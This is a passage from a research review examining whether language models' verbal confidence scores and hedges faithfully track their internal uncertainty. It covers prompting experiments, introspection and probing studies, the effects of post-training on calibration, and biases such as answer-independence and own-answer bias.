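In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested newer models with a short version of the *MetaFaith* prompt as a baseline for their training method. The prompt describes the model as "an agent with high metacognitive sensitivity", asks for a succinct answer and tells it to hedge precisely if uncertain. It contains no hedge list, so the results mainly show the effect of claiming high sensitivity. All five researchers had worked on *MetaFaith*, so this is not an independent replication.

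The table gives average cMFG* scores over the ten datasets. The last column leaves out ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Change without ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.52 | 0.62 | +0.04 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.54 | 0.66 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.63 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5 | not reported | 0.61 | not reported |
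| Gemini 3 Flash | not reported | 0.66 | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not reported | 0.70 | not reported |

ARC-Challenge accounts for more than half of the gain for the three Qwen3 models. Their scores on it rose from 0.06 or 0.07 to about 0.70. A score of 0.07 means that a model's wording and measured confidence differed by 0.93 on average over its range of confidence, close to the largest possible gap. Since all three sizes did equally badly on this one dataset, a problem with the format or the scoring seems more likely than extremely poor wording.

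The prompt also didn't improve any of the three Qwen3 models on PopQA or SimpleQA, which contain the obscure questions where it should have helped most. Qwen3-8B's score on SimpleQA fell from 0.57 to 0.47. On the older cMFG measure, its overall average fell from 0.53 to 0.51. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points for each of the three models, and Liu and colleagues now list reduced accuracy as a drawback of metacognitive prompting.

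The baseline is also unclear. According to an appendix, the original models received the same metacognitive prompt as the prompted ones. If so, the prompt can't explain any difference between them. This may be a mistake in the description, but it makes even the small gains uncertain.

The paper gives no scores for the hosted models without the prompt, so it doesn't show how much the prompt helped them. Their scores with the prompt are modest. GPT-5 scored 0.50 on PopQA and 0.52 on SimpleQA, about what a model would get by never hedging if its confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher, at 0.62 and 0.70. The researchers turned off extended reasoning or set it to the lowest level, so these figures don't show what the models could do with more time to reflect. With the researchers' training method, even Qwen3-1.7B averaged above 0.80.

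Comparisons between the 2025 and 2026 scores need care because both the formula and the judge changed. The new judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and its example of a sentence with "probably" has a rating of 0.789 instead of 0.689. The same hedge therefore probably counts as more decisive than in the original experiments, and a model could get a different score for identical answers.

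## Whether a model can read its own uncertainty as it writes

The second premise is that the run in which the model writes its answer contains some information about its confidence. This is harder to satisfy than it sounds, because intrinsic confidence depends on other answers that never appear in that run.

Just before a model writes the year of Tycho Brahe's death, it also assigns some probability to other years, even in a single run. These probabilities come from the model's last layer and aren't fed back to the model as input. But attention, which lets the model's computation at one token draw on earlier tokens, still gives it access to the activations its earlier layers produced at that moment. If those activations reflect how probable the other years were, they could influence the confidence score that follows.

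Word order also affects what the model can base its confidence on. In "1601. Confidence: 80%", the year is already in the text when the model writes the score. In "He probably died in 1601", the model writes "probably" before the year, so the hedge can depend only on what the model has already computed about the year.

### What would count as reading an internal signal

A model can give a sensible confidence score without any information about its own uncertainty. It can judge that a question about the producer of an obscure film looks hard, which a person or another model could do just as well. It can also write "80%" because people often write that in similar text.

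Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, exclude such cases by counting a process as introspection only if it reveals a model's internal states more reliably than any process available to an outsider that takes the same amount of computation. They were replying to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), whose definition requires only a causal link between the internal state and the report. In their counterexample, someone takes a sleeping patient's temperature, and the patient then wakes up, reads the thermometer and reports a fever. The report is accurate and was caused by the fever, but it isn't introspection.

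In their experiment, four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then said whether their sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from the same text, and they didn't beat chance at either.

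In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) add the stricter condition that the report must come from a representation of the internal state, not merely from the state itself. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its internal representation of the review, but nobody would call that introspection.

The second premise doesn't need this stricter condition. If a model hedges more whenever its own answers would vary, the user benefits whether or not the model represents its uncertainty as such. But the hedging must reflect this model's uncertainty, not just the difficulty of the question. A score based on difficulty alone would help somewhat, but it would be wrong for questions that are hard for most models and easy for this one, or the reverse.

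### Where the stated score comes from

Researchers have three main tools for studying an open model's activations. Probing shows what information the activations contain. Patching copies activations from one run into another to test whether they affect the output. Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations to push the output in a particular direction.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used all three on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They showed it a trivia question with its own earlier answer, then asked it to pick one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence when it reaches the request or has already done so by the end of the answer, before the prompt mentions confidence.

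A model has mostly assessed its confidence before stating it. When researchers steered the activations at the line break straight after the answer, the stated confidence rose or fell, but steering at the next token had no effect. When they replaced the answer's tokens with averages, confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in a single layer, recovered 24% of the loss, while restoring them one token later recovered none. When they moved line-break activations from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer hadn't changed.

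To trace the route, the researchers stopped the model from attending to particular parts of the text as it wrote its score. With a very short prompt, blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of scores, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did, while blocking the line break changed about 21%. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct route from the line break made no difference, probably because the information could travel through the many tokens in between. The main pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and, with some exceptions, in a reasoning model, Magistral Small.

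The activations at the line break hold more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. But stated confidence was slightly worse than the answer's average log-probability at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75), so some of the additional 38% may be bias.

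Changing the activations at the token just before the answer had no effect on the model's stated confidence. This result gets less attention in the paper but matters more for faithfulness. The model computes its probabilities for the start of the answer at that token, so information about rival answers should be easiest to find there. The model therefore seems to score the answer it has written rather than recall how much likelier that answer was than its rivals. The two will often agree, but a model could score "1601" highly after writing it even if it had been almost as likely to write "1600". Kumaran and colleagues didn't measure how often the model would give the same answer again, so the size of this difference is unknown.

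### A signal before the answer

Miao and Ungar looked for a signal earlier, before the model had written anything, which is when a model would need one to hedge before making a claim. They had three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times, then trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with that share at 0.80. The target is accuracy rather than agreement among the answers, so a question that the model always gets wrong in the same way counts as low.

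A separate probe predicted the confidence that the model stated when the prompt asked only for a rating. The two probes used nearly perpendicular directions in the activations (cosine similarity below 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs but fails to read it out.

The angle is weaker evidence of this divergence than it looks. If two activations always rose and fell together, a probe using only the first and a probe using only the second would be at right angles and still agree perfectly. The paper also compares sets of ten directions, which were about as far apart as random sets, but that comparison has the same weakness because it also measures angles. The scores show the divergence more clearly. On mathematics problems, the models' stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.15 to 0.36,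 although a probe could predict their accuracy quite well.

Miao and Ungar then steered the model until its stated confidence matched the probe's estimate for each question. Calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral-7B and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B. So the stated confidence is easy to change, and the activations contain information that can make it better calibrated. But the researchers connected the two, using a probe that had learned from marked answers which pattern goes with being right. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model could find that pattern without those answers.

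The wording of the request also changed how the two signals were related. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the direction for high stated confidence was slightly aligned with the one for high accuracy, with a cosine of up to +0.26. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the two directions were largely opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a problem interferes with rating it. But their joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they use activations from the end of the prompt, when the model hasn't written any reasoning. Written reasoning therefore can't be the cause, and the request for a solution seems to be enough to produce the effect.

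### The model's own uncertainty or a hard question

A probe that predicts a model's accuracy before the model answers may only be detecting that the question is hard. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by training probes on one model's activations to predict whether a different model would answer correctly. If a model's activations contain private information about its own knowledge, they should predict its success better than another model's activations do.

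On full test sets, probes on another model predicted a model's failures as well as probes on the model itself in most cases. This held for two of the three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B) on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics. One reason is that these models tend to succeed and fail together. Any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a sign that one will fail is usually a sign that the other will too.

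The researchers therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Each model's own activations had a consistent advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still none on mathematics. The factual advantage grew in the deeper layers, as expected if it came from whether the model had recalled the fact. All the probes did much worse on these disputed questions than on the full sets, so the part of the signal found only in a model's own activations is small and hard to read.

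*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) also found little sign of private knowledge in larger models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. When the models saw the answers as well as the questions, Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did. In a second comparison, the two did about equally well on either model's answers. If Llama had private knowledge, it should have predicted its own success better than Qwen did, but it didn't in either comparison.

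Comparing two answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. Across different questions, activations from early in the reasoning, before the model had settled on an answer, added little to predictions of success based on question difficulty. They still helped to distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same question. The activations therefore contain some information about the particular attempt, at least in these unusual models.

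### Describing the other answers without sampling them

The most direct behavioural test is to ask a model what else it might have said. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) did this using SelfReflect, a measure of how well a short text summarises a model's possible answers. For the question "What is the main city of France?", a good summary might be that the model is 75% sure of Paris but might also answer Toulouse or Marseille.

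SelfReflect takes a new answer from the model, hides a word in it, and has a judge model guess the word. The judge guesses once using the summary and once using 50 sampled answers. The score is the distance between the two sets of guesses, which should match if the summary contains the same information as the samples. In a check with summaries of known quality, 94% of the time SelfReflect gave a complete summary a better score than one that left out some possibilities.

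The researchers tested 16 ordinary models on three sets of factual questions. The table averages their published scores over the models, in thousandths.

| What the model wrote | Average distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 98 |
| A summary of its possible answers, in one run | 103 |
| The same, after reasoning about the possibilities | 105 |
| A summary of 10 answers it had sampled | 93 |
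| A summary of 20 answers it had sampled | 92 |

When a model was asked to describe its possible answers in one run, the description reflected them less accurately than letting the model answer normally did. Reasoning about the possibilities made the description even less accurate. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern.

An ordinary answer is a strong baseline here, because it is the ideal summary whenever the model would always say the same thing. Gemma 3 27B did so on 71% of questions, but Qwen2.5-1.5B did so on only 17%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the one-run summaries were at most 2 points better than an ordinary answer, while summaries of samples were 7 points better.

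On 36% of questions, Qwen2.5-72B's reasoned summary listed several answers although its samples all gave the same one. These errors suggest that the model, when asked for possibilities, supplied plausible answers that it would hardly ever give when sampled. A reflection prompt that asks for sources of doubt could produce doubts in the same way.

The models could write a good summary once the sampled answers were in the prompt, so in a single run they lacked usable information about the spread of their answers, not the ability to describe it. However, listing rival answers with their likelihoods is harder than giving one score, so a model that fails at it might still have a rough sense of whether its answer is likely to be right.

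Even single scores don't behave as if they came from one distribution. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models how confident they were in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. Since only one option can be right, the four figures should add up to 100%. When the prompt presented the options as the model's own answers, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. This fits the Gemma results, in which the model judges whether the answer in front of it looks right and takes little account of the other options.

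### Acting on confidence and predicting behaviour

Some of the best evidence that models have a usable signal of their own uncertainty comes from experiments where the model never gives a confidence score. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) borrows a method from animal research. In its "Delegate Game", a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, and the goal is for the team to get as many right as possible. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

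Many of the 17 models tested did this to some extent. After controlling for visible cues to difficulty, such as topic, length and human difficulty ratings, Ackerman found that the correlation between delegating a question and having failed it in an earlier test never exceeded 0.3. Few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions. Delegation correlated more strongly with the model's own uncertainty, measured by the spread of its answer probabilities where token probabilities were available. This correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, and newer models tended to do better.

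This is good evidence for the second premise, since the spread of answer probabilities is close to intrinsic confidence and the model had to decide before answering. The main doubt concerns the controls. Ashuach and colleagues found that other models' activations predict very well which questions a model will fail. Human ratings and question length capture only part of the difficulty that models share, and the uncaptured part may explain some of the remaining correlation.

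A later study from Kumaran's group, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), connects such decisions to stated confidence. Models answered a question, rated their confidence and later chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. According to the summary in *Not One Belief* (2026), stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while token probabilities tracked correctness. Steering the activations along the direction for stated confidence also changed how often Gemma models abstained. Stated confidence is therefore connected to the models' behavior, but it may measure something closer to commitment than to the chance of being right.

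Models may also be able to predict their own choices. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that models predicted their own outputs better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). In one task, GPT 5.2 predicted, without reasoning, how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning. These predictions were much closer to its eventual choices than the choices it made without reasoning. The researchers pooled ten runs to get each set of predictions, so the result doesn't show that a model can state the spread of its choices in a single run.

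Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, reached a much more negative conclusion with a broader test. They asked 12 model configurations, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with their behaviour. The correlation was 0.28 when the same models were asked about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when the researchers averaged the other models' predictions about themselves.

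Most of these behaviours have little to do with confidence in an answer. The closest is the capability test, which asked models how often they would answer correctly in different subjects. The correlation was 0.43 when the question was about the model itself and 0.40 when it was about AI agents in general. The models mostly found the same subjects hard, so very little of the variation was specific to one model. A stated confidence of 60% could likewise be a good estimate of how AI models do on such questions but reflect almost nothing specific to the model that gives it.

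In Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers used concept injection, adding the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations, and asked whether the model noticed anything. Claude models sometimes did, which the researchers interpreted as real but unreliable introspection. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on four open models and added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any injection. The models often reported an injection anyway. They seem to detect that something is unusual without being able to tell what. That might be enough for hedging, but neither experiment tested whether models also detect something unusual when they are about to give a wrong answer.

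### Missing signal or poor translation

This evidence has two possible explanations. The run that writes the confidence report may contain little information about how the model's answers would vary, and its scores may instead reflect how difficult the question looks and how plausible the answer seems. Alternatively, the run may contain that information, but the information barely affects the wording of the report.

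SelfReflect provides the strongest evidence that models lack a signal of their own uncertainty to read as they write, because models that could describe the spread of their answers when given samples of those answers could not do so without the samples. Probes that predict one model's success from another model's activations also support this view.

The evidence for poor translation comes from cases where a model's activations predict correctness but its stated score doesn't. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested two reasoning models and found that a probe on the activations did better than the stated score on every measure. On the obscure questions of SimpleQA, the stated scores of one of them, a Qwen model, had a calibration error of 0.66. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 for probes on questions where stated confidence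 was close to chance. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that activations clearly showed when a chain of calculations contained a corrupted step, while stated confidence depended only on whether the final answer looked plausible.

A model can't necessarily use a signal that a probe can find. Kumaran and colleagues could predict a model's stated confidence from its activations at certain tokens, even though changing those activations didn't affect the confidence it stated. Probes also learn from thousands of graded answers, and a prompt alone doesn't give the model that feedback. Training can provide it, which is why training improves confidence reports in ways that prompts may not.

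Both readings may be right, but about different quantities. A run of the model seems to contain a rough estimate of whether an answer is likely to be right, based largely on difficulty, though the model's words express this estimate with considerable distortion. There is much less evidence that a run contains the spread of rival answers, which is how researchers usually define intrinsic confidence. If so, the second premise is partly true, and it holds better for a confidence score given after an answer than for a hedge written before it.

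A prompt can do less when the model has no signal of its own uncertainty. It can make the model hedge more, either overall or on questions that look hard. It can also try to produce the missing signal by asking for several attempts in one reply, but the model writes each attempt with the earlier ones in its context, so they aren't independent samples.

A prompt can do more when the signal is present but the model translates it poorly into a score. It could ask for the score after the answer, ask for it in a separate message that doesn't also request a solution, or attach consequences to it. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that asked for a confidence score, announced points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and added principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini then declined 64% of the questions it would have got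 wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. When the prompt simply invited it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it declined 88% and 53%, so it was more cautious but less selective.

A prompt can make a model's behaviour depend more on some sign of likely error. But that sign may be how obscure the names in the question are. The researchers did slightly better with GPT-5 mini when they ranked its answers by stated confidence and withheld the lowest.

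It is not yet known whether reflection prompts work in this way. Kumaran and colleagues kept the wording of their prompts fixed and left the effect of telling a model to respond "uncertainly" or "confidently" as a question for later work. Such an instruction might change the evaluation that forms at the end of the answer, or only the words the model chooses when it states its score.

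## Why prompted reports stay overconfident

The third premise is that a prompt can make a model's report depend on its confidence. The prompt has to make the model more cautious about the answers it is unsure of, rather than just more cautious overall. Most of the evidence suggests that prompts change a model's overall reported confidence more easily than they change which answers get low scores.

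### Hedging every answer or only the doubtful ones

Suppose a model states 95% confidence in each of five answers when simply asked for a score. A prompt that makes it hedge everything might have this effect:

| Question | Intrinsic confidence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 100% | 95% | 75% |
| Author of *Middlemarch* | 90% | 95% | 75% |
| Year of Tycho Brahe's death | 70% | 95% | 75% |
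| Birthplace of a minor poet | 60% | 95% | 75% |
| Producer of an obscure film | 50% | 95% | 75% |

A prompt that makes it hedge only the doubtful answers might have this effect:

| Question | Intrinsic confidence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Author of *Middlemarch* | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Year of Tycho Brahe's death | 70% | 95% | 75% |
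| Birthplace of a minor poet | 60% | 95% | 60% |
| Producer of an obscure film | 50% | 95% | 50% |

Both prompts lower the average score from 95% to 75%. The average gap between stated and intrinsic confidence falls from 23 points to 3 when the model hedges selectively. It also falls to 17 points when the model hedges everything, although the reports on France and *Middlemarch* get worse and a reader still can't tell which answers to check. Unlike faithfulness scores and calibration error, AUROC and rank correlation don't improve when every score falls equally.

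Psychologists make the same distinction in signal detection theory. The criterion is how much evidence someone needs before answering yes, and sensitivity is how well their answers separate true cases from false ones. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) uses a related measure, meta-d′, to assess models' confidence ratings regardless of whether the ratings tend to be high or low.

Small changes to a prompt seem to affect mainly the criterion. In *Represented but misread* (2026), changing the order of the answer options moved models' criterion by 0.78 on average but their sensitivity by only 0.16, in no consistent direction. The models were judging texts, not their own confidence, so this is only indirect evidence about confidence reports.

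Training can also shift confidence scores uniformly. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) trained models to bring their stated confidence closer to their internal confidence. Afterwards, Mistral-7B's stated confidence was between 40% and 50% for most questions, so its scores had moved from one narrow range to another.

### Post-training rewards confident answers

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good replies. Later, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the assistant learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

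Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour high confidence scores. They took pairs of better and worse replies and made two copies of each reply, adding a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even for the worse reply in a pair. Leng and colleagues also compared two models before and after preference training. On common-sense questions, the models' confidence scores were spread out before training and concentrated near the top afterwards.

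In the researchers' training runs, calibration also got worse when none of the training prompts asked for a score. The reward model would then have had few scores to reward, so higher rewards for high scores may not explain the decline. A general preference for replies that sound sure could explain it, but the experiment with copied replies did not test for one because it varied only the number at the end.

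Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of post-training from the effect of the chat template. They tested six open models on MMLU and measured each model's confidence in all four answer options. The table shows the averages of their published calibration errors.

| Confidence measure | Base model | After post-training | With the chat template as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
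| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call post-training the root cause. It does account for most of the error in token probabilities, but almost two thirds of the final error in stated percentages was already present in the base models. A model that gave 100% to all four options would have an error of 0.75, so even the base models were doing badly. Base models haven't learned to follow instructions, so their percentages may be poor for other reasons, but post-training clearly didn't turn accurate reports into inaccurate ones.

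Even a perfectly faithful report would pass the rise in the first row on to the reader. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Mistral and Llama models through the stages of post-training and found that the later stages increased the number of confident errors by up to 13.7 times.

The method of post-training affects calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on identical data in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence. Reinforcement learning made calibration worse, as did direct preference optimization, which learns from preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. However, the preference data were unusual because the rejected reply for mathematics and trivia was always empty, so those examples included no rejected wrong answers. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) adds that post-training changes where in a chain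 of reasoning the model's token-level confidence is informative, so one calibration figure can't fully describe its effect.

### Scores cluster on a few high values

A model that almost never gives low confidence scores can't use them to flag doubtful answers. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses from three open models to each of a large set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and scores clustered near the top of the scale for both right and wrong answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum scores in over 90% of cases when simply asked for a percentage.

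A model can contradict itself between runs while reporting high confidence each time. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) describes a model that gives answer A with 100% confidence and then, asked the same question again, gives answer B with 95%.

Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for accurate confidence scores. Calibration error fell but AUROC did not improve, as happens when confidence shifts uniformly. They explain this by showing that the training signal for any score is proportional to how often the model produces it. A model that outputs "40%" once in a thousand attempts gets almost no feedback about when that score is right, so training mostly moves it between the few high scores it already uses. After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

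Confidence scores in a narrow range can still be informative if correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model's confidence separated right from wrong responses with an AUROC of 0.88. But leaving out relevant information lowered its confidence by only about 5 points, and conflicting information had no significant effect. Changing the format of the prompt lowered it by about 3 points. A program could use a threshold to detect such small differences, but someone reading one answer at a time would probably miss them.

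### Learning how confidence sounds

Xiong and colleagues suspected that models copy their scores from the way people write about confidence. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) looks for evidence of this in training data. It mainly uses the OLMo family because those models' training text is public.

For each test question, the researchers retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence and the score. To estimate each document's influence, they compared its gradient, the direction in which training on it would change the model, with the gradient of the full exchange, including the score. If the two gradients point the same way, the document probably pushed the model towards producing that exchange.

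In OLMo2-13B, the documents about confidence tended to have more influence. Documents about the subject won about 44% of comparisons, a win-to-loss ratio of 0.78. The ratio was 1.42 for OLMo2-7B and 1.16 for the older OLMo-7B, so in those models the documents about the subject won more often. In *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness*, a University of Vienna doctoral thesis that includes this work, Xia (2026) concludes that models can learn how to sound confident without learning when confidence is warranted.

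The conclusion is plausible, but this experiment supports it only weakly. Leaving the stated score out of the calculation hardly changed the ratios (0.75 instead of 0.78 for OLMo2-13B). Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also suggests that the ratios depend mostly on the question, the answer and the request, and very little on the score they are meant to explain. The retrieval step matches words rather than meanings, as the researchers acknowledge, and they did not retrain any model without the documents to see whether its scores changed.

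### The answer may hardly affect the score

Confidence in an answer should change when the answer does. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested whether it does in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected up to 30 different answers to each trivia question, presented each one to the model as its own answer, and recorded the probability of each possible confidence score. They compared these distributions in pairs using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and at most 0.69.

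Many of the pairs had a divergence near 0. In another test, Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with meaningless padding tokens, and the models still gave high scores. The researchers conclude that confidence is nearly independent of the answer and that this is a primary cause of overconfidence.

The threshold for treating two distributions as similar, a divergence of 0.1, is generous. If a model choosing between two scores gives the higher one 90% of the time after one answer and 60% after another, the divergence is only about 0.06, although the difference would matter to a user. Clustering also affects the test, because a model that gives every answer 9 out of 10 will show no difference between answers.

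*Calibration Is Not Enough*, by Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), gives an example from a much larger model from Mistral, with 123 billion parameters. When the model was asked the genre of *Amen*, a situation comedy, its sampled answers included drama, rap, rock and reggae. It gave every answer a confidence of either 0.85 or 0.95. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that confidence was also insensitive to the answer in models that read images. Replacing the answer left confidence nearly unchanged in 58% to 72% of cases, and in 78% to 89% after training meant to improve calibration.

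To measure how much the answer matters, Kim and Kang gave five open models a question and a ready-made answer, without saying who wrote it, and had each model write only the probability.

| Change to the supplied answer | Change in stated confidence |
|---|---|
| A correct answer in place of a plausible wrong one | +0.056 |
| The standard form of a correct answer in place of another accepted form | +0.114 |
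| The model's own wrong answer in place of another model's | +0.044 |

The correct answer got a lower confidence score than the plausible wrong one in 22% of pairs and the same score in 46%. Kim and Kang also found that how a correct answer was written affected the score twice as much as whether the answer was right, though they tested this only on trivia questions. When they supplied the answer to a completely different question, average confidence was only 0.18. The scores therefore do depend on the answer's content, and absurd answers get low ones. The models are much worse at detecting plausible wrong answers, which are the errors users are least likely to notice.

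Kumaran and colleagues found that the answer played a stronger role, since Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence depended on activations just after it. However, *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) describes components that inflate stated confidence and respond to the answer largely regardless of whether it is correct.

Ignoring the answer wouldn't by itself make a model overconfident. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues simulated a confidence score that depends only on the difficulty of the question. With difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, its calibration error was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83. Such a score can't separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, but it isn't too high on average. Ignoring the answer therefore explains why models' scores don't fall for wrong answers, but the high starting scores must have another cause, such as post-training or imitation.

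### Models trust their own answers more

Asking a model to reflect on its own answer may raise the confidence it reports. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. On MMLU, models reported higher confidence when the answer appeared as their own, by an average of 18 points when they gave percentages and 27 points when they used a scale of verbal levels. For percentages, the difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3-30B. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 11 points for percentages and 22 for verbal levels.

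Here the models were more confident in their own answers than in the user's, even though models often defer to users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right, since it would otherwise have given a different one.

The MMLU figures may exaggerate the bias in normal use. The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so at least three quarters of these answers were wrong, and many were ones the model would never have chosen. The wording also differed between prompts, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. But the bias also appeared on grade-school mathematics problems, which had no listed options. The average difference there was 10 points for percentages and 14 for verbal levels.

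Part of the bias may come from the model's own beliefs, regardless of who is credited with the answer. In Kim and Kang's experiment, models assigned 0.044 more confidence to their own wrong answers than to another model's, even though nothing identified the author. Relabelling the answer wouldn't remove that preference.

### Different requests, different scores

The wording of a prompt can change a model's confidence score as much as the answer does. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence in them with seven prompts that meant the same thing. Some changed the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 10 or a percentage), some asked for "certainty" or "probability" instead of "confidence", and some offered verbal levels. For one GPT-4o answer about a children's television series, the scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Format may explain part of this extreme case, because one prompt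 labelled the levels with letters, starting with "a" for "Almost No Chance", and choosing the wrong letter could turn near-certainty into its opposite.

Across nine models, stated confidence was less robust to rewording than the other four methods tested, although larger models were steadier. It was also less sensitive to changes of answer than random numbers were, but this is less serious than it sounds, because the sensitivity measure counts any difference between the scores for different answers, and random scores do fairly well on it just by varying.

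Confidence scores also vary when the prompt stays the same. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) had a Claude model rate its confidence several times on each question. The typical standard deviation was 0.02 on a broad test of academic subjects and 0.13 on harder, graduate-level science questions. On the harder questions, a difference of 0.10 between two answers' scores could easily be noise.

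The internal measures that researchers compare with stated scores are unstable as well. In Kim and Kang's comparison, stated scores had an AUROC of 0.70, which beat token probabilities read after the bare question but not those read under the prompt that produced the answer. Switching between these two ways of reading token probabilities also changed which measure had the lower calibration error in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

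Most of that change came from the instruction. Asking only for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, removed the advantage of stated scores. Under the prompt that had produced the answers, average token probability was also higher than accuracy in all 20 combinations. By that measure, the models were too sure, so some of their overconfident reports may have been faithful.

### What a better prompt could change

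Own-answer bias is the easiest of these problems to reduce. A user can start a new conversation, paste in the question and the answer, and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. In the MMLU experiment, attributing the answer to the user reduced the calibration error of stated percentages by 0.18 on average. Part of the improvement may come from more than a uniform drop in confidence, because the model's confidence in some wrong answers fell from as much as 60% to nearly zero. But the main results don't include AUROC, so they don't show how much better the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

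Using one wording throughout makes scores easier to compare, though it doesn't make them accurate. Anyone testing a reflection prompt should also try several wordings of the plain request. Otherwise, an improvement might come from a change of scale or from the word "certainty" rather than from reflection.

Telling a model to give low confidence scores where appropriate can also move its scores out of their usual range. But unless the model has some basis for deciding which answers warrant low scores, it will lower the scores of right answers too.

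A prompt can't undo post-training or change what the model learned from its training text. If the model's own probabilities are too high, correcting them requires information about how often the model is right, which reflection alone doesn't provide.

Seo and colleagues tested the most direct remedy for answer-independence, telling the model to consider its own answer when stating its confidence. The table shows the results on trivia questions, first with the default request and then with this instruction added.

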